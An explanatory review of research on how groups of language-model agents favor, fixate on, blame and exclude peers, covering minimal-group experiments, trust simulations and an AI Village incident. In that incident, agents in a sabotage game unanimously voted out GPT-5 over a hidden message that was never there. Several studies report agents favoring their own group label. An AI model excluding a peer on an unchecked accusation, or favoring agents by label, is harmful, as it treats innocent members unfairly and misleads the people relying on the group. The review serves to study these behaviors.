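# Exclusion and targeting among groups of language-model agents

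## What do exclusion and targeting mean in a group of AI agents?

Groups of AI agents sometimes favor certain peers, focus attention or blame on one member, or vote a member out, without being told to single anyone out. In the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a common goal, DeepSeek-V3.2 mistakenly saw a hidden message in GPT-5's badly indented code, and the agents voted GPT-5 out of the team for the day. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, the organizers' own account by Tekofsky, reports that the vote was unanimous and that GPT-5 was innocent.

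Researchers have begun to study this behavior in controlled experiments and simulated societies, much of it in 2026. A large part of the difficulty is describing what happened, because "excluded" could apply to a lying agent that everyone sensibly ignores, an agent that loses a game in which someone has to lose, or an agent whose messages never reached anyone.

### What an agent knows about its peers

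A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, with instructions, tools and usually a memory of earlier steps. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the loop used in the AI Village. At the start of a session, the model receives a prompt that contains its name, a description of the Village, its tools, the current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a limited history of its work on the computer. It reasons about this text and takes a single action, such as a click or a message to the chat. Then the loop repeats. After 40 actions, the agent must choose what to write to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent condenses it.

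The context window is the amount of text that a model can work with at one time. Information outside it doesn't affect the agent's next decision unless the agent looks it up. In most of these systems, memory is a file of notes that the software pastes into the next prompt, and the notes lose detail each time the agent summarizes them. One Village agent, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." This loss of detail matters for how agents treat each other. Suppose an agent notes that a peer's code looks odd and that it has not checked why. After two summaries, all that remains may be that the peer is suspicious, and the agent starts its next session with that conclusion.

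Agents know each other only through messages, names, labels and records. In a minimal example from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), eight agents with the handles A1 to A8 belong to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Each round, every agent divides ten points between two peers, and a line in the log records who gave how much to whom and which group each belongs to. After ten rounds, about thirty logged events are all an agent knows about the other seven, and Chen introduces a stranger with one more line.

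An experimenter can manipulate a group of agents in ways that are impossible with a group of people, such as deleting a name, swapping a label, or giving every member an invented past. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with agents from different model families in which the researchers mislabeled some agents and so traced the group effect to the family name shown in the prompt. In this literature, a group label is a name of this kind, often an arbitrary one. Agents that share the deciding agent's label are its in-group, and the rest are its out-group.

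### What makes a pattern emergent

It makes sense to call exclusion or targeting emergent only if nobody instructed the agents to single anyone out and the pattern depends on their interaction. The second condition comes from physics. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes it as interactions producing collective states that the properties of the individual agents do not fully determine. The paper uses "prejudice" for a bias inside one agent and "discrimination" for its collective manifestation. An agent that gives more points to its own label in a single decision, with no history and no other agent responding, has a bias, but not an emergent one.

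The first condition is harder to apply than it looks. In the Village game, agents built a computer game together while a secret die roll could make any of them a saboteur for the day. The rules therefore primed the agents for suspicion, but the agents themselves decided whom to suspect.

Simulator code raises the same problem. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026) proposes switching off any module that could produce the behavior by design, keeping everything else fixed, including the random seeds, and measuring again. For example, if negative messages spread faster than positive ones only while a sentiment-amplifying component runs, the designer built in that pattern. The paper tests this procedure only in simulation. If the pattern persists with the module off, its cause is still unknown, since, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out, the appearance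 of a pattern does not identify which rule produced it.

### Five patterns and how to count them

The words for these patterns come from human quarrels and have many connotations, so it helps to tie each one to something an observer can count in a log.

| Term | Meaning | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Favoritism | Better treatment of some peers than of others whose conduct has been the same | Points given to one peer minus points given to the other |
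| Fixation | Far more attention to one peer than its role or conduct explains | The peer's share of messages or mentions, against the share that its role predicts |
| Asymmetric blame | Holding one member responsible for failures more often than its actual share of them | Share of accusations against share of errors |
| Targeting | Several hostile or critical acts, by one agent or many, converging on the same member | Hostile messages, accusations and votes per member, and how many agents they come from |
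| Exclusion | Shutting a member out of communication, resources, decisions or the group itself | Votes to remove, unanswered messages, loss of access |

These counts mean little without a comparison. Chen measures an agent's favoritism as the points it gives an in-group candidate minus the points it gives an out-group candidate, so an agent that gives six points to the first and two to the second scores four. Chen then compares this score with the same agent's score in a situation that differs in exactly one respect, such as whether the labels are hidden.

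Whether blame is fair depends on how an agent's share of the accusations compares with its share of the errors. Suppose five agents make 20 errors between them, and one agent makes four of those errors but receives 12 of the group's 20 accusations. Its share of the blame is three times its share of the errors. If it had made 12 of the errors, the same 12 accusations would be fair. This comparison only works if somebody knows who made which error, which is easy when the experimenter planted the errors and often hard otherwise. Deciding which agent or step in a shared task caused an error is called failure attribution.

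Attention has a different baseline. An agent that coordinates the others will get most of the messages in any sensible team, and a peer that keeps breaking the build will get many too. Fixation is attention beyond what such reasons explain. It need not be hostile, since an agent could send half its messages to a peer whose work it keeps praising.

The number of agents targeting a member can mislead. *Jumping on the 'bad'wagon?* notes that exclusion among people is typically a group effort, in which one person starts it and the others defend the target, watch, or go along. These roles are worth distinguishing among agents too, because a vote count alone doesn't separate independent judgments from repeated ones. Eight accusations are eight judgments if each agent examined the work. If only one agent examined it and the other seven repeated the charge, there is one judgment plus conformity,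 which means adopting what other members do or say.

### When exclusion is fair, and when the rules force it

Some members deserve to lose their standing. If an agent keeps reporting made-up test results, its peers should stop relying on it, because the group would be worse off if they kept trusting it. Research on people supports the general point. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* cites laboratory experiments in which participants could pay into a common pot and ostracize each other. The option to ostracize raised both contributions and net earnings, whereas fines did not raise net earnings.

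A warranted sanction responds to something a member actually did. It should also apply to any other member that did the same thing, and be in some proportion to the harm. Targeting is unwarranted if the conduct never happened, if several members did it and only one was punished, or if a member lost its place over a small mistake. Treating peers differently because they behaved differently is not favoritism. When Chen set a stingy member of the agent's own group against a generous outsider, eleven of fifteen OpenAI models sided with the outsider.

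False reports, which the gossip study also considers, create an intermediate case in which a group can mistake a cooperator for a cheat and exclude it. Each member acts reasonably on the record it has, but the exclusion is still a mistake. Agents are very vulnerable to this because they have only the record to go on. An assessment has to establish what the excluded member did, to settle whether the sanction was warranted. It also has to establish what information the other members had when they decided, which helps to locate the fault. The fault may lie with a bad report rather than with the agents that believed it.

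When a game's rules require eliminations, an elimination is not evidence that the models are inclined to exclude, but the choice of victim is still informative. The *Elimination Game Benchmark* has language models talk in public and in private and then vote each other out, until two finalists plead their case to a jury. If eight players enter, names and seats are shuffled, and the players are otherwise alike, each should be voted out first in about one game in eight. If one player goes first in half the games, something about it is drawing votes, and the next step is to find out whether that is its label, its style or its play. The rules of the Village game let the agents call up to four meetings a day and vote, but did not require them to remove anyone, so the decision to hold a vote is also evidence there.

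Agents can also shut a member out without deciding to. *Motives matter* (Iannuzzelli, Gonsalkorale and Williams, 2024) lists four motives for ostracism (excluding and ignoring someone) among people: punishment, self-protection, following the situation's norms, and "oblivious" ostracism, where the source never noticed the target. If the software passes on only recent chat messages, an agent that wrote early in a busy hour may get no reply because its message had dropped out of everyone's prompt, and the log would look much as it would if the others had ignored it on purpose.

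### The human research behind the experiments

Most experiments on favoritism among agents derive from one design. In 1971 Tajfel, Billig and colleagues asked whether people would favor their own group when neither self-interest nor past hostility gave them a reason to. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group they belonged to. They said the groups were based on the participants' answers, but had assigned them at random. No participant knew who else was in their group. Each then divided money between anonymous others by choosing among fixed pairs of payments.

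The pairs of payments set different aims against each other. Suppose a participant must choose between giving 11 to a member of their own group and 9 to an outsider, or giving 8 and 3. The first option pays more in total and more to the in-group. The second widens the gap from two to five but gives the in-group three less. Tajfel and colleagues found that the in-group's profit significantly affected how participants divided the money, but the total did not. The clearest effect came from participants trying to maximize the difference between the groups, even when their own group received less.

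Later studies have supported the basic effect, but its strength varies. A meta-analysis that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize found more discrimination when experimenters primed loyalty or competition, and less when they emphasized equality. A 20-country study found in-group favoritism in every country, but to varying degrees.

The cause of the minimal-group effect is less settled than textbooks suggest. The usual explanation is that people favor their group because it is part of their social identity. *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (Deschrijver and Ramsey, 2025) reports seven experiments, with more than 1,400 participants, that removed the groups. Each participant divided resources with one other person, who either had or had not given the same estimate, liked the same painting or got the same coin flip. Participants still divided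 resources unequally, awarding 43.1% more money in the "same" conditions. Sameness alone may explain some of the favoritism that psychologists had attributed to group identity. That would bring the minimal-group effect closer to homophily, the tendency to form ties with those who are similar, or to treat them better. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) documents homophily in marriage, friendship, work, advice and most other kinds of tie.

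Research on ostracism offers a way to count exclusion. In Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game, participants believe they are playing with other people, but a program controls the throws. Included players get an equal share of the tosses, while ostracized players get two at the start and then none. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 such studies with 11,869 participants and found that ostracism had a large average effect, more than 1.4 standard deviations, on outcomes such as mood, sense of belonging and behavior toward others. The measure is easy to apply to agents, as a share of messages or tasks, but the distress found in people does not carry over with it.

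*A dual-motive model of scapegoating* (2012) defines scapegoating as attributing inordinate blame for a bad outcome to a target. It ties the behavior to two motives, relief from guilt and a sense of control, and in its experiments a threat to either one increased scapegoating. Asymmetric blame among agents matches the behavior in this definition, but a log of accusations cannot show whether the agents have either motive.

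### Similar behavior, unknown motives

Among people, motives help predict what they will do next. Iannuzzelli and colleagues asked participants to imagine giving a friend the silent treatment, either as punishment or for self-protection. Those who imagined punishing the friend reported more anger, which was associated with stronger intentions to continue and to recruit others. Those who imagined protecting themselves reported more guilt, which was associated with a weaker intention to continue. Similar behavior in a group of agents does not show that they have similar feelings or motives. If an agent writes that it feels betrayed, that sentence is output from a model trained on human text, which includes many accounts of people feeling betrayed.

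Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) go further in *Same Method, Different Task*, arguing that a model that learned to predict text has never had anything at stake in the social life it describes, so it can reproduce cooperation or punishment without the interests that drive them in people. In one condition of their pilot, agents drew supplies from a shared stock and needed an average of at least 13.75 units a period to survive eight periods. Taking more would have harmed nobody, but between 22% and 32% of the agents, depending on the model, ran out and were removed. Downes and colleagues think the agents were following a familiar script about sharing, though in a person this might pass for self-sacrifice. They call the result suggestive and concede that the pilot cannot rule out other explanations.

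Their general claim about stakes is open to dispute, but the definitions above don't depend on it. Deschrijver and Ramsey's result supports the narrower point in humans. People who divide money unequally may do so for a different reason than psychologists had assumed for decades, and this possibility emerged only after an experiment without groups.

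## Do agents favor members of their own group, and why?

In most experiments so far, agents favor members of their own group once they can see who belongs to which group. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) let 20 agents interact for 500 turns and varied whether they could see each other's group labels. Half of the agents were labeled Kappa and half Tilon, words unrelated to the task. All the agents in a run used the same model, one of six small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Lee ran each model 20 times in each condition.

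At each turn, the software picked an agent and a partner at random, and the agent chose one of six acts toward that partner. Every agent also had a trust score for each of the other 19, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1. Fixed rules updated the scores after each act.

| Act | Change in the actor's trust in its partner | Change in the partner's trust in the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
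| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Stay neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticize | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The partner accepted an alliance only if its trust in the actor was above 0.55. Gossip also lowered the listener's trust in the third agent by 0.05. Each prompt showed the agent its current trust scores, so earlier acts could influence later ones.

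Lee measures an agent's in-group bias as the difference between two averages:

*in-group bias = average trust in the agent's own group − average trust in the other group*

An agent that trusts its nine groupmates at 0.70 on average and the ten outsiders at 0.65 has a bias of +0.05. The prompt never showed a partner's group in the hidden-label condition, but it showed every agent's group in the visible-label condition. The scarcity condition kept the labels visible and let each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns.

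| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Visible, with scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 |

With hidden group labels, the bias was close to zero for every model. With visible labels, all six models slightly favored their own group. Qwen3's bias of 0.100 is smaller than the effect of a single compliment, and OLMo's 0.014 is about a tenth of a compliment's effect. For Falcon, visible labels lowered trust between groups without raising trust within them. Its average trust was about 0.67 with hidden labels. With visible labels, trust within groups stayed at 0.67 and trust between groups fell to 0.62.

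The prompts in the visible condition repeated the labels up to 21 times, far more often than a participant in a human experiment would see them. Lee therefore ran a version that showed each agent only its own label and its current partner's. The bias shrank to between 34% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral) of its original size but remained detectable in all six models.

### Different acts for different peers

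The agents favored their groupmates without becoming hostile to outsiders. No model criticized or gossiped more when group labels became visible. Llama's overall mix of acts barely changed, but it complimented groupmates 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, who got more neutral acknowledgments instead. Qwen3 had the widest gap, staying neutral with outsiders 30.1 points more often than with groupmates.

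In one Qwen3 run, an agent in the Kappa group with the assigned personality "diplomatic and fair" met an agent from the Tilon group and, on the next turn, another Kappa agent. It trusted both equally (0.50), but it gave the Tilon agent a neutral greeting and the Kappa agent a compliment. Neither message looks unfair when read alone, and a tally of acts by type would reveal the pattern only if it separated acts toward groupmates from acts toward outsiders.

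These small differences add up under the simulation's rules. The 500 turns were spread over 190 pairs of agents, so each pair met about 2.6 times. A compliment raises each agent's trust in the other by 0.15. If groupmates get 12 more compliments per hundred meetings than outsiders do, trust within groups should end up higher by about 0.12 × 0.15 × 2.6, or 0.047. Llama's measured bias was a little lower, at 0.033, perhaps because trust scores cannot rise above 1. If a compliment changed only the trust of the agent giving it, the expected figure would halve even though the model behaved the same way.

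Lee therefore treats the trust bias as an outcome of the simulation, and the difference in acts as the direct measure of the model. Lee's separate calibration fits these runs poorly. It puts the bias at about 0.012 for each percentage point of difference in treatment, which would predict about 0.14 for Llama, over four times what the simulation produced. The bias was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects the gap to widen further in longer runs. But the growth couldn't last under these rules. Almost no act lowered trust, and the scores stop at 1, so trust in outsiders would eventually catch up.

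### Why scarcity lowered the bias

Lee expected the bias to be at least as strong under scarcity, based on realistic conflict theory, which holds that competition for resources intensifies hostility between groups. Instead, the bias was weaker in all six models. Lee tested only for an increase, so the paper includes no significance test of the decrease.

Part of the drop in bias came from how the limit was enforced. When an agent that had used up its allowance tried to cooperate, the software replaced the act with a neutral one. OLMo cooperated on 68% of turns without the limit and about 23% with it, close to the maximum allowed, so it had few chances left to treat groupmates better. Llama rarely cooperated anyway, and its bias fell because it gave compliments on about 93% of turns under scarcity, up from 85%, which left fewer neutral acts for outsiders to receive. It's also doubtful that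 the agents were competing at all, since one agent's allowance took nothing away from another's.

A similar problem affects Lee's test of whether the agents were just following a hint. The agents might have treated groups differently only because the prompt mentioned groups. Lee reran the simulations with a prompt that told agents that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition between groups mattered. Lee argues that this stronger hint should have increased the bias if the agents had been following one. The bias halved in Qwen3 and nearly vanished in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. But those last three models gave compliments on 98% to 99% of turns under the new prompt, which left them almost no room to favor anyone, so the test doesn't rule out that the agents were following a hint.

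The agents' stated reasons don't settle it either. Each agent had to write a one-sentence private reason for its act. When labels were visible, 7% to 31% of these reasons mentioned a group name, depending on the model, compared with about 1% or less when labels were hidden. One Qwen3 agent's reason for staying neutral began "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction", although the prompt did not describe the groups as rivals. Lee concludes that the models actively use the group category in their decisions. The reasons show that the label can enter a model's written reasoning, but most of them didn't mention it, even in models that clearly treated the groups differently.

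### What a bare label does

Agents in Lee's simulation see both group labels and their history with each partner. Late in a run, an agent may see that its partner is a fellow Kappa and that its trust in that partner has reached 0.80, and either could prompt its next compliment. One-shot experiments remove the history by giving an agent a label and asking it for a single decision about peers it has never met, much as Tajfel and colleagues did with schoolboys.

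*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) describes an early test of group favoritism with eight models, which ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 in the paper's 2024 revision. Each model chose between two ways of dividing points between itself and a simulated partner, for example 600 for itself and 200 for the partner, or 400 each. Some prompts first told the model whether it shared a group with the partner, based on a color drawn from an envelope, a taste in painters, a hometown or a school. Leng and Yuan then estimated how much weight the choices gave to the model's own payoff, the total payoff, equality and getting ahead of the partner.

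Sharing a group made a substantial difference in only the two strongest models. It raised the weight on the total payoff by 0.19 in GPT-4 and 0.40 in Llama 3 70B, and lowered the weight on the model's own payoff. A weight of 1 would roughly mean that the factor alone decided the choice. Most of the other models showed small effects or none. Hometowns and schools are not arbitrary labels, so the result doesn't isolate the minimal-group effect, but it suggests that group labels mattered more to more capable models at the time.

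Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, followed Tajfel's procedure more closely. They sorted 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent picked one of 13 columns in a table of payoffs, where columns nearer one end gave more to one recipient and less to the other. Unbiased choices should cluster near the middle. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's group, choices shifted toward that recipient in all three kinds of table they tried. The shift disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human, so the favoritism depended on what the agent believed about the outsiders and was not a simple preference for its own label. Wang and colleagues attribute the disappearance to a norm about treating humans well that the models learned in training.

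One weakness of one-shot tests is that the minimal-group experiment is famous, so a model may recognize it. When *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the task to the open model gpt-oss-120B, the model often declined to divide anything. In one standard version, it refused 23.8% of the time when the prompt gave it no personality, but only about 2% of the time when the prompt described it as agreeable or disagreeable. When it did answer, it showed modest favoritism. Favoritism scores leave out refusals, so two prompts can produce different scores partly because the model refused in different cases.

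### Making generosity cost something

Wang and colleagues followed Tajfel in having the agent give away points it could not keep. Chen ran an experiment in which the agent could keep the points, testing fifteen OpenAI models, from gpt-4.1-nano to GPT-6 Astra, and three Claude models.

Eight agents in two arbitrary groups first share points for ten rounds. Each agent then makes a series of single decisions, with no memory of the other decisions in the series. In one version, the agent splits ten points between a groupmate and an outsider and is told in the prompt that it will receive nothing either way. In the other, it can also keep some or all of the points. In both versions, favoritism is the gap between the groupmate's points and the outsider's.

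By showing or withholding the labels and the log of past rounds, Chen separates two effects:

*cue effect = favoritism with labels only − favoritism with neither labels nor history*

*history effect = favoritism with labels and history − favoritism with labels only*

For gpt-4.1-mini, the results were as follows, in points out of ten:

| | Giving costs nothing | Giving costs the agent points |
|---|---|---|
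| Cue effect | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| History effect | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Sum | 6.65 | 5.61 |

When the agent could not keep points for itself, the group label alone accounted for almost all of the favoritism. The label's effect was 6.23, which corresponds to giving about eight points to the groupmate and two to the outsider, with no information except two meaningless names. When the agent could keep points, the label's effect fell by more than two thirds and the history became the main source of favoritism. The 95% interval for the history effect was 2.95 to 4.59 when the agent could keep points, and it included zero when the agent could not.

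The cue effect fell partly because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to share. Splitting those six in the same proportions as before would cut the gap from 6.23 to about 3.7. The measured gap was half that, so the agent also divided what it gave more evenly. Chen edited the original prompt, which had no option to keep points, one phrase at a time. Deleting the sentence about receiving nothing lowered the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one peer from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points lowered it to zero. Chen interprets this to mean that the model acts out its group membership when it gives up nothing by sharing, and largely stops when sharing leaves it with fewer points.

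The sums in the bottom row of the table show that, after ten rounds of history, gpt-4.1-mini favored its group almost as strongly with a stake as without one. For gpt-5.6-terra, one of the stronger models, the sum was about 10 in both versions. With a stake, it gave everything to its groupmate even though it could have kept the points. So a stake removes most of the favoritism between agents who know nothing about each other, but it may reduce favoritism only slightly in a group with a history of it.

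The pattern held across most of the other models. In all twelve models with a costless cue effect above 3 points, the effect fell by 2 to 7 points once giving had a cost. The history effect when giving had a cost was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of them. Chen reports finding no published minimal-group study of language models that used a costly task, but wrongly counts Leng and Yuan's study as costless. Their models divided points between themselves and a partner. Leng and Yuan found that a label still mattered when the model's own payoff was at stake, which fits the cue effect of about 2 points that remained in Chen's experiment.

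### How history builds favoritism

Favoritism increased with more rounds, though some models reached their limit sooner than others. The history effect was already 7.4 points after two rounds for gpt-5.6-terra, while for gpt-4.1 and o3 it was still rising after ten or more. The effect was smaller in larger societies. With gpt-4.1-mini, it fell from 5.95 points in a society of four to 3.49 in one of eighteen, which Chen attributes to the difficulty of tracking who belongs to which group. When a group of three faced a group of nine, the effect was stronger among agents in the smaller group (5.8) than in the larger one (4.3).

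The history also affected how agents treated strangers. In a single log line, Chen gave the labels of two newcomers and stated that neither had interacted with anyone. When there was a stake, ten rounds of history added 3.49 points to gpt-4.1-mini's favoritism toward the newcomer who shared its label. Because that newcomer had no history of its own, the agent must have based the added favoritism on what it had seen other members do.

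Chen found that agents often kept favoring members of their own group when the decision prompt hid the group labels. An agent that identifies with its group should behave this way, but the result is weak evidence of group loyalty because hiding the labels concealed very little. The agent still had its log, which recorded that A3 was on its team.

Chen gave the same two peers new names that did not appear in the log. When the group labels were also hidden, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5. When the labels were visible, the new names made little or no difference in most models, because the agent could tell whom to favor from the label alone. The agent needs to be able to connect a peer to the log, either by name or by group.

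Chen presents this as a correction to studies that mistook recognition for lasting bias, and cites Lee. But it doesn't undermine Lee's main result, because Lee's agents showed no bias in the hidden-label condition, where they never learned their peers' groups.

### Scripted histories

The alias test shows that favoritism depends on the log, but not what in the log produces it. To find out, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with scripted histories. In the polarized script, each group favors itself; in the egalitarian script, everyone splits points evenly; and in the reversed script, the agent's own group favors the other group. In another script, the records of individual peers conflict with their groups' behavior. Groups generally favor their own members, but one groupmate gave the agent 0 to 2 points every time, and one outsider gave it 8 to 10.

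The table shows the favoritism that followed in seven of the eighteen models when there was a stake and labels were hidden at the moment of decision. A negative number means the outsider got more.

| Model | Polarized | Egalitarian | Reversed | Stingy groupmate, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
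| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

In every model, favoritism nearly disappeared after an even history, and agents favored the other group after a reversed one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the reversal was almost perfectly symmetrical. An agent with a fixed loyalty should have favored its own group whatever the log contained, though perhaps more in some cases than in others. These results also weaken the suspicion that agents are just reproducing the textbook experiment from their training data, in which people favor their own group.

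The last column shows that individual reputation can outweigh group membership. The eleven OpenAI models that favored the generous outsider did so by margins ranging from about 1 point in gpt-4o to almost 9 in gpt-5.6-terra. The four smallest models favored the stingy groupmate. For models between these extremes, labels could change which agent they favored. When Chen showed the labels at the moment of decision, gpt-4.1 went from favoring the outsider by 1.6 points to favoring the groupmate by 0.5.

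Chen concludes that these agents favor their own group because they conform to what they have seen it do. In Chen's account, group labels extend this behavior to strangers, and an individual's reputation can override it. The evidence against a fixed loyalty is strong, but the evidence for conformity is less complete.

In the polarized script, the agent's groupmates were also the peers who gave it the most, so an agent that only returned favors would also give them more. Reciprocity can't fully explain the results of the newcomer test, because a newcomer has given the agent nothing. But an agent might expect newcomers to be as generous as others with the same label, which isn't quite the same as copying a norm.

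Chen also split the polarized log into the agent's own past allocations and everyone else's. gpt-4.1-mini showed 5.07 points of favoritism when it saw only its own allocations and 4.21 when it saw only the others'. Most other models also responded strongly to both. An agent can repeat its own earlier choices to stay consistent, without considering groups.

With a stake and no history, most models still gave a groupmate about two points more than an outsider. Conformity can't explain this gap, because the agents had seen no earlier behavior to conform to. The most plausible reading is that a group label sets a weak default in favor of the agent's own group, which even a short history can strengthen, cancel or reverse.

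### Changing groups

Chen also looked for loyalty by offering agents a free move to another group, in societies with three groups of unequal wealth. Agents could keep their points if they moved, but hardly any accepted. None did with eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and at most 10% did with six others. This resembles loyalty, but the agents' stated reasons were mostly about reciprocity. For example, they said that members of their group had consistently returned their support.

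Chen then gave every agent a scripted future in which it had moved anyway. Agents in 14 of the 15 models favored a stranger from their new group over one from their old group, by as much as 9.8 points in gpt-5.6-terra. The models differed in how they treated old groupmates they knew. Five, including o3 and GPT-6 Astra, kept rewarding those who had treated them well, while gpt-5.6-terra and the gpt-4 models switched their generosity entirely to the new group. An agent that stops favoring strangers from its old group as soon as its label changes isn't very attached to the group itself. Chen's other experiments, on persecution by an agent's own group and on scandals, mostly fit this account.

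Printing each agent's wealth beside its name in the prompts also reduced gpt-4.1-mini's favoritism, from 6.7 points to 4.0. A detail that a designer might add for realism can therefore change how much favoritism a simulation shows.

### Newer models that split evenly

Judged by live play alone, the newest models in the experiment appear to no longer favor their own group. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also split them evenly.

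The scripted histories suggest a different explanation for two of the models, Astra and Sonnet 5.5. After a polarized history, Astra favored its group by 5.61 points and Sonnet 5.5 by 5.74, about as much as gpt-4o. Astra responded mainly to other agents' past allocations, which produced 4.96 points of favoritism, compared with 0.23 for its own. In live games among copies of Astra, every copy opened with an even split, so each observed even splits as the norm and continued making them.

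Opus 5.5 behaved differently. After the polarized history it favored its group by only 0.83 points, but it followed the reversed history (−3.23) and rewarded the generous outsider (−4.02). It copied generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favoritism toward its own. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favor its own side, which limits how far it conforms. No other model in the experiment behaved this way, so how common that reluctance is and which part of training produces it are unknown. Chen did not run the most capable Claude model.

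The difference between Astra and Opus 5.5 matters to anyone who tests agents before using them, because both pass a test in which copies of the same model play together from a clean start. If Astra then joined agents that already favored their own group, it would see a record much like the polarized script and might start to take sides. Chen tested this with a written history, not a live mixed group.

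### How firm the numbers are

The effects Chen measured depend on the prompt's wording. Chen repeated the main tests with four versions of the prompt, including one in plain prose and one that replaced "group" with "team". In the costless task, the cue effect moved by 3 to 5 points between versions, and it reached the maximum of ten in two models when the prompt said "team". With a stake, the cue effect stayed small under every wording, but the history effect was less stable. In gpt-4.1-mini, the model in the worked example above, it dropped from 3.77 to −0.10 when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, and in gpt-4o it dropped from 2.45 to 0.58.

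Chen claims a history effect above 2 points under every wording for only nine of the stronger models, and gives effect sizes in general a margin of about 2 points. The smaller models' figures describe their behavior under one particular prompt.

The samples are also smaller than the totals of about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls suggest. Agents in one society share a history, so each society counts as a single observation, and each combination of model and condition had only four to eight societies. That is enough to detect an effect of 5 or 8 points, but results are much less reliable for differences of about one point. When counting agreement across models, Chen treats the fifteen OpenAI models as separate cases, although they come from one company and probably share much of their training.

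Lee's six models come from six developers, so the basic finding about visible labels is harder to attribute to one company's methods. However, all six are small, and Lee did not test any of the large commercial models. The two experiments also share no models, so we can't tell from them whether Lee's agents would have stopped favoring their groupmates if each compliment had required them to give something up.

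## Do agents concentrate their attention on particular peers?

In the agent networks that researchers have measured, a small share of members receives a large share of the replies and votes. The same is true of people. *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) compares social media platforms that differ in size, topic and rules, and on every one a small fraction of users gets most of the attention. Unequal attention is therefore weak evidence that agents single anyone out. It matters more whether attention is more unequal than chance or usefulness would make it, and whether it would settle on the same members if the group started again.

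### How popularity attracts links

In preferential attachment, new links go mostly to members that already have many. Suppose four agents have 6, 2, 1 and 1 links, and a newcomer will link to one of them. A standard model makes the chance of choosing an agent proportional to its number of links raised to a power, μ:

| | Agent with 6 links | Agent with 2 links | Each agent with 1 link |
|---|---|---|---|
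| μ = 0 (links don't matter) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| μ = 1 (proportional) | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| μ = 2 | 86% | 10% | 2% |

The first agent may have gained its lead by luck, but that lead keeps bringing it more links. At μ = 1, large networks develop a few big hubs and many members with few links, much like follower networks among people. When μ is above 1, a handful of hubs end up with nearly all the links.

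De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, tested which pattern of links GPT-3.5-turbo would produce in a simulated social network. The model played each newcomer and chose whom to connect to from a shuffled list of all the members. Each member had a random three-character name, and in some runs the list also showed how many links each one had.

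When the model could see how many links each member had, a handful of members received almost all the links. When the counts were hidden, some members still became far more popular than others because the model preferred certain sequences of letters in their names. De Marzo and colleagues confirmed this by randomly reassigning the names before each choice while keeping track of every member's links.

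| | Link counts visible | Link counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Names fixed | A few hubs with nearly all the links | Unequal, led by members with favored names |
| Names reassigned each time | Unequal, close to μ = 1 | Close to random |

In this experiment, an agent could become popular because of its name rather than its role or conduct. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may not have the same preferences. But an experimenter who finds that agents favor one peer should still reassign the names and check whether the favorite changes.

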